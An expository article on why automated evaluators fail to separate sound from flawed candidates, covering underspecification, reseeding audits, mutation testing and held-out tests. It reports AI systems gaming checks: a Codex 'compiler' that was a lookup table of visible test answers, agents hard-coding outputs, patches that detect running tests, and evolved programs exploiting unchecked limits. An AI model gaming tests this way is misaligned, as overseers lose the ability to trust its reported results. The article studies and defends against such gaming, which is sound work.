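# Raising evaluator resolution with held-out tests, randomization and diverse candidate sampling

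## What an evaluator cannot tell apart

An automated search proposes many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one and keeps the best. Engineers use such searches to design robot controllers, drug molecules, computer programs and plans for power systems. Each proposed solution is called a candidate, and the procedure that scores it is called the evaluator. An evaluator might be a physics simulator, a suite of software tests or a model that predicts a chemical property. It stands in for the true target, which is what the designer wants from the candidate in real use. Running the evaluator is usually much cheaper than a real-world trial because it leaves things out. For example, two controllers can make a robot walk equally well in a simulator even though only one can keep it upright on wet grass.

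An evaluator's resolution is how finely it distinguishes candidates that differ on the true target. Designers can raise it with tests held out from the search, randomized conditions, targeted searches for failures, slower but more faithful checks, or physical trials. Each of these requires extra resources. Working out how useful a given check is takes a little set theory and probability.

### Scores and the classes they create

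The evaluator is a function E that assigns each candidate a score. Two candidates x and y belong to the same equivalence class when E(x) = E(y). Every candidate falls into exactly one class, so the classes form a partition of the set of candidates.

Real scores are noisy, so designers usually treat scores within some tolerance ε as equal, but the resulting groups can overlap. With a tolerance of 0.5, 90.0 matches 90.4 and 90.4 matches 90.8, but 90.0 does not match 90.8. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing one reference model and collecting every model whose error is within ε of that model's error, with ε chosen to suit the application. Dividing the scale into fixed bins also works.

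A class of candidates that an evaluator scores the same is harmless if all its members do equally well on the true target. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) gave the exact condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which studies how much can be learned from data about a reward function, the numerical objective that a learning system maximizes. Applied to an evaluator E and a true target V, the condition is that E is fine-grained enough if E(x) = E(y) always implies V(x) = V(y). For example, a test suite for a sorting program doesn't need to distinguish two correct programs that name their variables differently.

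If we add a check T and keep the results of both E and T for each candidate, two candidates stay in the same class only if they match on both. The new partition therefore refines the old one, meaning that each old class either stays whole or splits, and no classes merge. A separating test is a check that gives different results for at least two candidates in the same equivalence class.

Splitting a class is easy, but most ways of doing it are useless. For example, programs that pass the same tests differ in source file length, but sorting them by length doesn't help the designer. A useful check must give different results within the class, and those differences must track differences in the true target. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) measures the gap between these two conditions on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems write patches for real software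 faults and a project's tests judge the result. The study generated new tests on which a passing AI patch and the developers' own patch behaved differently. These tests separate patches by construction, yet only 28.6% of the patches they flagged were certainly incorrect. For the others, the difference in behaviour was not enough to determine whether the patch was correct.

More decimal places on the same score cannot break an exact tie. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects. Some problems required a condition such as positivity to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, and the system exploited the gaps. If an evaluator checks that a function stays above zero by sampling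 it at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between two of those points passes just as a sound one does. Computing the thousand values to fifty digits would not reveal the dip, but checking one more point inside it would. Skalse and colleagues proved the general result that anything computed from a quantity inherits all of that quantity's ambiguities, so rescaling, ranking or reformatting a score cannot break its ties.

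Extra digits do put near-tied candidates in order, but that order may mean very little. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. The predictors differed only in which marker they used from each cluster of nearly interchangeable markers. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer who used the fourth decimal of the British scores to pick a winner would have gained almost nothing for the second population.

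### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues call a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on data held out at random from the training source. The pipeline selects only on that performance, so its choice among these predictors depends arbitrarily on the random seed, the starting values or a setting an engineer picked for convenience. These predictors may well include a good one, but nothing in the pipeline favours it. The researchers found underspecification in image, language and medical systems as well as in toy models.

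The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for an average time D. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that rate, not β and D separately. To use invented values, the growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day and when β = 0.4 per day and D = 10 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Data from after the growth slows would separate the two cases.

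"Arbitrary" here means unrelated to the true target, not that every member of the class has an equal chance. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of models for financial time series, treats the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model to its data) as a hidden prior that favours some equal-error models over others.

The idea is older than the term "underspecification". D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, traces it to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 wrote of a "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Later authors named the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. In *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), models share a Rashomon set if they perform similarly on every metric in a list, and models in the set exhibit multiplicity if they differ on a further metric. These definitions are very close to the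 vocabulary used here, with the list corresponding to the evaluator and the further metric to a separating test.

Structural failure, in which the predictor that scores best is necessarily wrong, is a different problem from underspecification and needs a different remedy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse on that data, even though there would be no ink in use. Comparing identically trained predictors helps to distinguish the two problems, because they should all show the same defect if the failure is structural but differ from run to run under underspecification.

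This distinction determines where a new check has to go. If the top class holds both sound and flawed candidates, a designer can run the check at the end, on the tied candidates alone. Under structural failure, the sound candidates are further down the ranking, and breaking ties at the top only picks among flawed ones. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of structural failure. The search evolved small programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard when space runs short. Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6, the same as discarding nothing. Both programs had lost the code that cuts the list of memory entries down to the permitted number, so they kept everything, and the evaluator never checked the length of the list.

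The team made the evaluator enforce the limit, restored the missing code and reran both programs with 88% of the memory discarded. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best policy that stayed within the limit scored 84.6. Before the limit was enforced, the top class contained only programs that broke it, and the score could not reflect the large difference in quality between these two.

### What one check does to a tied class

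Suppose that a search has left a class of tied candidates, some sound and some flawed, and the designer runs one further check on them. The check can err by a false pass, when it accepts a flawed candidate, or by a false rejection, when it refuses a sound one. Let p be the share of sound candidates before the check, r the rate at which the check refuses sound ones, and f the rate at which it accepts flawed ones. A fraction p(1 − r) of the class is sound and passes. A fraction (1 − p)f is flawed and passes. Among the candidates that pass, the sound share is therefore

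p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

In an invented example, 1,000 candidates tie and 300 of them are sound. The check passes 20% of the flawed candidates (f = 0.2) and rejects 5% of the sound ones (r = 0.05). This leaves 285 sound candidates and 140 flawed ones, so the sound share rises from 30% to 67%.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The check multiplies the odds of soundness by (1 − r)/f, which here is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If that ratio is 1, the check discards candidates without improving the mix, because its split is unrelated to the true target. In the example, removing every false rejection would raise the sound share of passing candidates only from 67% to 68%, while halving the false pass rate would raise it to 80%. A second check can improve the odds by as much again, but only to the extent that the two checks miss different flaws. The result also depends heavily on the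 starting share. With 30 sound candidates in the thousand, the same check reaches just 13%.

Drawing more candidates does not remove this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the probability that a system submits a correct answer when it draws N candidates and picks at random among those that pass. This probability is the sound share in the formula above multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes. In the invented example, it is 28.5% with one draw, 63% with five and 66.8% with ten, and then approaches the ceiling of 67%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already argued that no computing budget can get a weak model past this limit when the tests accept wrong programs.

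The value of f depends on the source of the candidates as well as on the check. Iyengar compared 17 language models, all old by now, on a standard set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the check and a much larger suite to determine which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the check ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, apparently because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

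Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass, those from weaker models are wrong more often. This looks like the opposite result, but both can hold because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that pass. The two rates are connected by p, the share of programs that are correct before testing. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, and ignore false rejections. With the measured values of f, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often.

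### Why search can do worse than a random pick

So far p has been the share of sound candidates in the class, which assumes that the designer picks from it at random. But a search finds some members much sooner than others. If the search is ten times as likely to propose any given flawed candidate as any given sound one, its pick from the thousand tied candidates is sound 300/(300 + 7,000) of the time, or about 4%, compared with 30% for a random pick. A pick that passes the check is then sound 17% of the time, down from 67%.

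We should expect a bias in this direction because a sound candidate has to get everything right, including what the evaluator ignores, while a flawed one can get those parts wrong in many ways. Evolutionary biology has the clearest theory of this effect. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) models populations in which many genetic sequences produce the same trait and some traits have far more sequences than others. The time until a trait first appears is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. In the paper's RNA simulations, common traits often took over the population even when much fitter but rarer ones were accessible. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) cites discovery times that differ by several orders of magnitude.

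Engineering searches do not mutate at random in quite this way, so the theory applies to them only by analogy, but software shows the same imbalance. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined two systems that repair programs by trying many small patches against a test suite. For 45 of 69 real defects, the space of possible patches contained no correct patch, and for most of the others it contained only one. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and up to a thousand times more common. If one in 500 passing patches were correct, the check from the invented example would raise the share of correct patches from 0.2% to about 1%. Widening the space added correct patches for more defects, but the systems often repaired fewer, partly because they found wrong patches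 that passed the tests before they found correct ones.

Sometimes a search finds no sound candidates. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a run that evolved fifty programs for managing a cache, a small fast store of recently used data. All fifty under-reported the extra data they kept about each stored object, yet the evaluator's scores showed an improvement of 3% to 5.1% over a simple baseline. When p is zero, the formula gives zero no matter how good the check is.

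A flaw that raises the score is worse than one that only ties, because even a very rare one wins if the search runs long enough. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that when a system draws n outputs and keeps the top scorer, its chance of hitting a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and on n. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand turns up in about 1% of searches with ten draws and in 63% of searches with a thousand, and once it turns up, the system picks it. This happened in a longer run by Poudel and colleagues. At iteration 1,073, the leading program was a legitimate policy that scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program with the same missing slice as before had replaced it, with a score of 95.6.

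*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates communities of scientists who build theories from data they gather themselves and copy one another. Tuning the rules for copying to maximize the theories' apparent performance made their actual performance worse. Communities that favoured apparently successful theories explored a narrower range of ideas, and they weeded out poor explanations efficiently but failed to find better ones. The simulated scientists also chose where to collect data, which made their evaluator narrower over time. A fixed test suite does not narrow in this way, so the effect may be weaker in an engineering search.

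The bias can also help the designer. Prophet, one of the two repair systems that Long and Rinard studied, first tries the patches that most resemble successful human ones. In its standard search space, 19 defects had a correct patch, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The ordering produced this result without any improvement to the test suite.

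## Measuring how coarse an evaluator is

When a search ends, the designer can see how many candidates tied but not what share of them are sound. Two audits give a rough idea of that share before anyone adds a new check. In the first, the designer repeats the search, changing only arbitrary choices, and measures how much the winners differ on tests the search never used. In the second, the designer submits deliberately wrong candidates and counts how many pass.

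### Repeating the search with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues developed the first audit for machine-learning pipelines, but it suits any search that involves chance. It has four steps.

1. Run the search several times with the same data and the same evaluator. Change only choices that nobody has a reason to prefer, usually the random seed, which determines things like starting values and the order of the data.
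2. Keep the winners whose ordinary scores agree within a small tolerance.
3. Run them on stress tests, which deliberately depart from the conditions under which the search selected candidates.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test results with the spread of the ordinary scores.

If the winners differ by a tenth of a point on the ordinary score but by several points on a stress test, the evaluator has put different candidates in the same equivalence class. How much this matters depends on how well the stress test represents the true target.

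D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the ordinary test data by some feature and scores each part separately, such as a skin classifier's accuracy on each skin type. It usually takes the least work because it needs labels but no new data. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to models that predict survival after prostate cancer treatment. With everything else fixed, a later cancer stage should never raise predicted survival. Two models trained on the same data both broke this rule, in very different ways.

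In their largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on far more images. They then trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To stress-test the models on this task, they had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and measured how closely the ratings followed the actual share of women in each occupation.

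| Model and task | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, images | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender shares from 0.3 to 0.7 |
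| BERT, resolving pronouns | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender shares from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The spread depended heavily on the stress test. When the team changed the images' brightness instead, the standard deviations were only 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for BiT.

A wide spread can mislead, so D'Amour and colleagues check three of its properties, including its size relative to an outside reference and whether the ordinary score predicts the stress-test result. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. If the ordinary score does predict the stress-test result, the tolerance was too loose, and the designer can pick the model with the highest ordinary score. For BERT, the rank correlations between the two scores were only 0.21 on sentence similarity and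 0.08 on pronouns.

The last property is whether the differences are systematic, because a small test set produces some spread by luck. The team compared the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell at random. Ten copies of a skin classifier varied more than luck would usually produce on one skin type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but luck could explain the variation on another, with 437 images (p = 0.29). Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain this (p = 0.007).

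The audit can also show what a candidate relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Scores on the ordinary test ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more across the models. These changes also flipped some decisions, and between two models that differed only in their seeds, most of the flips were for different patients or times. A preliminary model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the models didn't need that information to do well on it.

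Researchers still use the protocol. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks. On held-out audiobooks, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. The rates differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, where the run that did best on audiobooks did worst.

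More test data barely reduced the variation between runs. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling uncertainty for a single run shrank ninefold. But the ratio of the worst accent group's error rate to the best group's still varied almost as much between runs, with its standard deviation falling only from 1.27 to 1.22. Larger and more varied training data helped more. With 460 hours of training data, the seed affected results more than the level of audio compression did on 23 of 30 fairness measures. With 960 hours, this was true of only 6.

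The spread between runs also shows how large a difference between two candidates must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a metric varies from run to run with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2 × σ. About 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Ginjala and colleagues measured σ = 0.108 for the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate, so two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 to fall outside that range. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes a similar correction for medical imaging, where variance between seeds means that more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

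The audit takes more work on physical machines because every trial takes a person's time. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four copies of SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images into arm movements, on the same 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%, but on the real arm they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten trials. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this failure to start because the human demonstrator always moved. The result did not hold for ACT, another model in the study. On the real arm, the differences between ACT copies trained with different seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

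A designer who finds a wide spread among runs will want to keep the best one. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for robots trained in simulation. Some runs learned to turn a peg around by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but required timing that real hardware tends to get wrong. The researchers added noise to each run's actions and kept the run that still succeeded most often. They found that the success rate under noise correlated well with real performance.

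But the best run on one stress test may not be the best on the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof guarantees that small changes to an image won't change a model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. For models that detect frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two sets was as low as 31%. A stress test used to choose the winner becomes part of the evaluator, so the designer needs a fresh test to confirm the choice.

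### Submitting wrong candidates on purpose

Repeating the search reveals differences only among the candidates it finds. In the second audit, the designer breaks sound candidates and submits them to the evaluator. The share of broken candidates that passes estimates f, the false pass rate in the formula for the sound share.

Software engineers have done this since the 1970s and call it mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the test suite on the changed version, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if every test passes. A surviving mutant points to a possible gap in the suite. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found strong evidence that tests which catch these artificial faults also catch real ones.

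Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one does the same thing whether its condition is `counter < 10` or `counter != 10`. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent in this way. No general procedure can identify them all, and counting them as false passes can badly inflate the false pass rate. If 12 of 100 mutants survive and 10 of those are equivalent, the true rate is 2 in 90, or about 2%, not 12%.

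The count also depends on where the mutants come from. Kiele and colleagues tested this on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task had a few original tests and a much larger extended suite, which they used to confirm that surviving mutants were faulty. With a simple rule-based tool, 4.4% of mutants on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. With language models given only the task and its solution, the figures were 12.2% and 23.0%. They rose to 87.7% and 79.1% when the models were also given the original tests and told to write a bug that would pass them.

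Wrong candidates are therefore most useful when they come from a source that resembles the search. If a model writes programs without seeing the tests, its ordinary mistakes are a good guide. For a search that runs for thousands of rounds and learns from its scores, programs written by an attacker who has read the tests are a closer match.

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human developers. They altered the project developers' own patches, and for 77% of the tasks at least one altered patch passed every test. In one task, the correct patch changes how a function escapes special characters and also updates a second function that reverses the escaping. The tests check only the first function, so a patch submitted by an AI system called Trae passed even though it left the second function unchanged.

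Gaps in the tests don't necessarily change the results much. Li and colleagues wrote new tests for 211 of the 500 tasks, and the share of tasks that the ten leading systems solved fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%. The original tests would have accepted some wrong patch on most tasks, but it was much less common for a system to submit a patch that failed the new tests.

### Wrong patches that coding tasks reward

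*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) ran this second audit on tasks of the kind developers use to train coding models. The model being trained earns a reward whenever its patch passes the tests, so a false pass rewards wrong code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. After its first attempt, Claude saw which tests had failed and tried again over two more rounds. A task counted as hackable if at least one such patch passed.

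The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported that 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were hackable, at a cost of about $6 in model use. Nine of the 14 accepted a patch from the first round. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a larger collection of similar problems. The attack gave a clear result on 16 of them, and 4 of those were hackable.

Later revisions changed these figures. On three of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the correct fix, so the count fell to 11. The R2E-Gym count is now between 2 and 4, because Rajan had not stored the patches and had to judge them from the attacker's descriptions. The latest revision, from November 2026, gives several rates for the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the attacker and what counts as wrong.

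| Attacker | What counts as a wrong patch | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any passing patch (first version) | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently from the correct fix on some input | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A human reader judged it a hack | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently on an input that the problem report describes | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Behaves differently from the correct fix on some input | 32.0% |
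| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the correct fix | Behaves differently from the correct fix on some input | 57.8% |

Some of the patches were blatant, including one that checked whether particular tests were running and changed its behaviour only then. Others were harder to classify. On the escaping task, Sonnet 4 made the same omission as Trae. Rajan labelled Sonnet 4's patches borderline, while Li and colleagues treat Trae's as incorrect.

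The sample is also small. A standard 95% interval around 11 out of 49 runs from about 13% to 36%. That interval assumes a random sample of tasks, but these came from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Each rate is a lower bound for its attacker, because the inputs Rajan used to compare patches can miss a difference.

Rajan then asked whether AI systems do better on the weak tasks. The first version of the study used 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that developers had rated equally difficult, the submissions succeeded 14.1 percentage points more often on the 14 tasks flagged as weak than on the other 35. The 95% interval was 11.8 to 16.5 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions had a gap in this direction.

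This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks are easier in some way that the ratings miss, nearly every submission will do better on them. The comparison is therefore between 14 tasks and 35. Suppose that success rates vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, an invented figure. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 30 × √(1/14 + 1/35), or about 9.5 points, so a gap of 14 points could plausibly be due to chance.

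The revised analysis is consistent with this: with the corrected flags, the gap falls to 7.6 points, which Rajan could not distinguish from the gaps that random flags produce. Flags from the stronger attacker give a gap of 28.6 points, but Rajan attributes this mostly to those tasks being easy to pass by any means, including a correct solution. Even a reliable association would not show that the models had exploited weak tests.

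Inspecting the patches that models submit is more direct. Rajan did this for DeepSWE 1.1, a 2026 benchmark on which a single round of attacks had found 9 of 112 tasks hackable. Among 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models, 542 differed from the reference solution in behavior the instructions required. Many of these differences were harmless or hard to judge, and a strict review confirmed only 12 of the 1,344 patches (0.9%) as wrong. That figure is also a lower bound, but it suggests that the share of tasks an attacker can break is a poor estimate of the share of accepted work that is wrong.

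### Reading a reassuring result

If either audit finds a single wrong candidate that passes, this proves that the evaluator has a gap, but finding none may only mean that the audit was too weak.

A small spread between runs can mean that they all share a defect. Cowling also trained a model called Diffusion Policy on demonstrations that began with a short pause before the person moved. It had the lowest held-out error of any model in the study, yet in 96% of trials the arm never left its resting position. When nearly every trial fails, the runs can't differ much. Structural failure produces this pattern, and only a comparison with the true target can reveal it.

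A handful of runs can also miss a problem that affects only some runs. If one run in ten is bad, six runs will all be good 53% of the time. Six runs also estimate the spread only roughly. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. D'Amour and colleagues add that changing only the seed underestimates the problem, since engineers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the optimizer and the batch size. They found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so agreement between runs on one test is little evidence of agreement on the others.

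A low number of false passes doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is reliable either. If it rejects all 50 wrong candidates in an audit, its false pass rate for candidates from that source could still be almost 6%, because an evaluator with that rate would reject all 50 about 5% of the time. A long search can find exploits much rarer than that.

An evaluator that rejects wrong candidates from one source may still accept wrong candidates from another. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to cheat the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 of the benchmark's tasks and damaged them mechanically, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders, including one that checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, accepted wrong outputs.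 The agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding a way to cheat.

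## Writing held-out tests and keeping them useful

Both audits can expose gaps in an evaluator, but neither closes them. One remedy is a held-out test. The designer withholds the test's content and results from the search, so the search cannot fit a candidate to it. After the search has finished, the designer runs the test on the winner or on a few tied candidates.

The designer can get held-out tests by setting aside a random part of the visible ones, which takes almost no work. Held-out tests written to check the same requirements in a different way catch different flaws.

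### Random draws and purpose-built tests

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designer wants. They held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, from each of 154 hard programming-contest problems. Three AI coding agents then worked on each problem in a folder containing the remaining tests, which they could read and edit. Nobody told the agents about the held-out tests.

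Of the 462 solutions, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these contained hard-coded answers. Three used a shortcut that worked on many inputs but did not solve the problem. The last four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow on a large case and one missed an edge case.

The study counts the honest attempts as false alarms because its aim was to detect cheating. A designer who wants a working program would count the missed edge case as a real flaw. The slow programs are false rejections only if real use allows more time than the tests did.

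The false passes are more worrying. Three times, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. One solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for every large one. If nearly all the large cases in a pool have the answer 0, nearly all the large cases in a random sample will too, so a program like this will usually pass.

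If a flawed candidate fails a share q of the tests in a large pool, ten tests drawn at random will all miss the flaw with probability (1 − q)^10. A program that has memorized the visible answers fails almost every new test, so ten are plenty to catch it. But ten tests will miss a flaw that affects 5% of the pool about 60% of the time, and they will always miss one that no test in the pool covers.

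Hidden tests drawn at random from a pool also copy the pool's mistakes. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but its tests accepted only one particular pair, so hidden tests drawn from them reject correct programs that give a different pair.

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to read each solution and judge whether it was a hack. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, so the hidden tests added little. This comparison favours the judge somewhat. People reviewed only 27 solutions, nearly all of which some method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not be counted. Contest programs are also short, and the paper cites other work in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench. Hidden tests are cheaper to run than a judge, and text planted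 in a solution cannot change their results. On problems with sound tests, no hard-coded solution passed every hidden test, so hidden tests make a reasonable first filter.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hidden tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole system from a written specification. The smallest system is a parser of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification already requires every combination, and a reference program for each task passes both suites, so the tests are possible to pass.

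The study measures the gap Δ = s_visible − s_hidden, where each s is the share of tests passed. Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods tested. Some of the databases passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

In the most extreme example, OpenAI's Codex wrote a C compiler that was just a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher. Running the hidden tests only on the winner would have exposed the table but would not have recovered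 the better compiler.

Larger systems tended to have larger gaps. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points, for the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only one run in ten exceeds). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fit is weak (R² = 0.21), so code size is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

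### Cheating or unfinished work

An unfinished program will do worse on harder tests even if no cheating was involved, though Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. If each feature works 97% of the time and failures are independent, a test that needs four features passes 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time, which is 8 points below the single-feature rate. This is much less than the 43-point gap, so most of that gap must come from features that work alone but fail together.

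The paper's evidence suggests that many of these failures were honest mistakes. When the team sorted the failures by hand, deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written each feature separately and never built the shared parts the features needed to work together. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which we would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of skill.

The team then expanded the visible suite with tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work once the visible tests covered it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Adding tests therefore helps only when the agent can pass them.

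I would read Δ as a measure of how much the visible suite overstates quality. The cause of the gap doesn't matter much when choosing between candidates, because a program that fails in use has received a false pass whatever the cause. The designer should also look at the hidden score, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero too.

Claude's C Compiler provides the best argument for purpose-built tests. An AI system wrote it under human supervision, and nobody had optimized it on SpecBench. It passes all of a standard suite of over 900 C programs, but on SpecBench it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected but accepted, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so even a very large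 random sample from it would not have revealed the problem.

Designers can hold out a random draw from the test pool to catch memorized answers, then write new tests for the parts of the specification that the pool doesn't cover. Good places to start are tests that combine features and tests with inputs the program should reject. A reference solution should pass each new test before the test is used for scoring.

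### How reuse wears out a held-out set

When a designer runs the hidden tests, dislikes the result and adjusts the search, information about those tests leaks into the search. After enough rounds, the search can fit the hidden tests too.

If the designer picks all the candidates before seeing any results, the damage is small. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. Suppose that n tests are a random sample of the cases that matter, and the designer scores k candidates on them. The probability that any score is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this probability to d and solving for ε gives

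ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

With 1,000 tests and d = 0.05, the possible error ε rises only from about 0.04 for one candidate to about 0.07 for 1,000 candidates.

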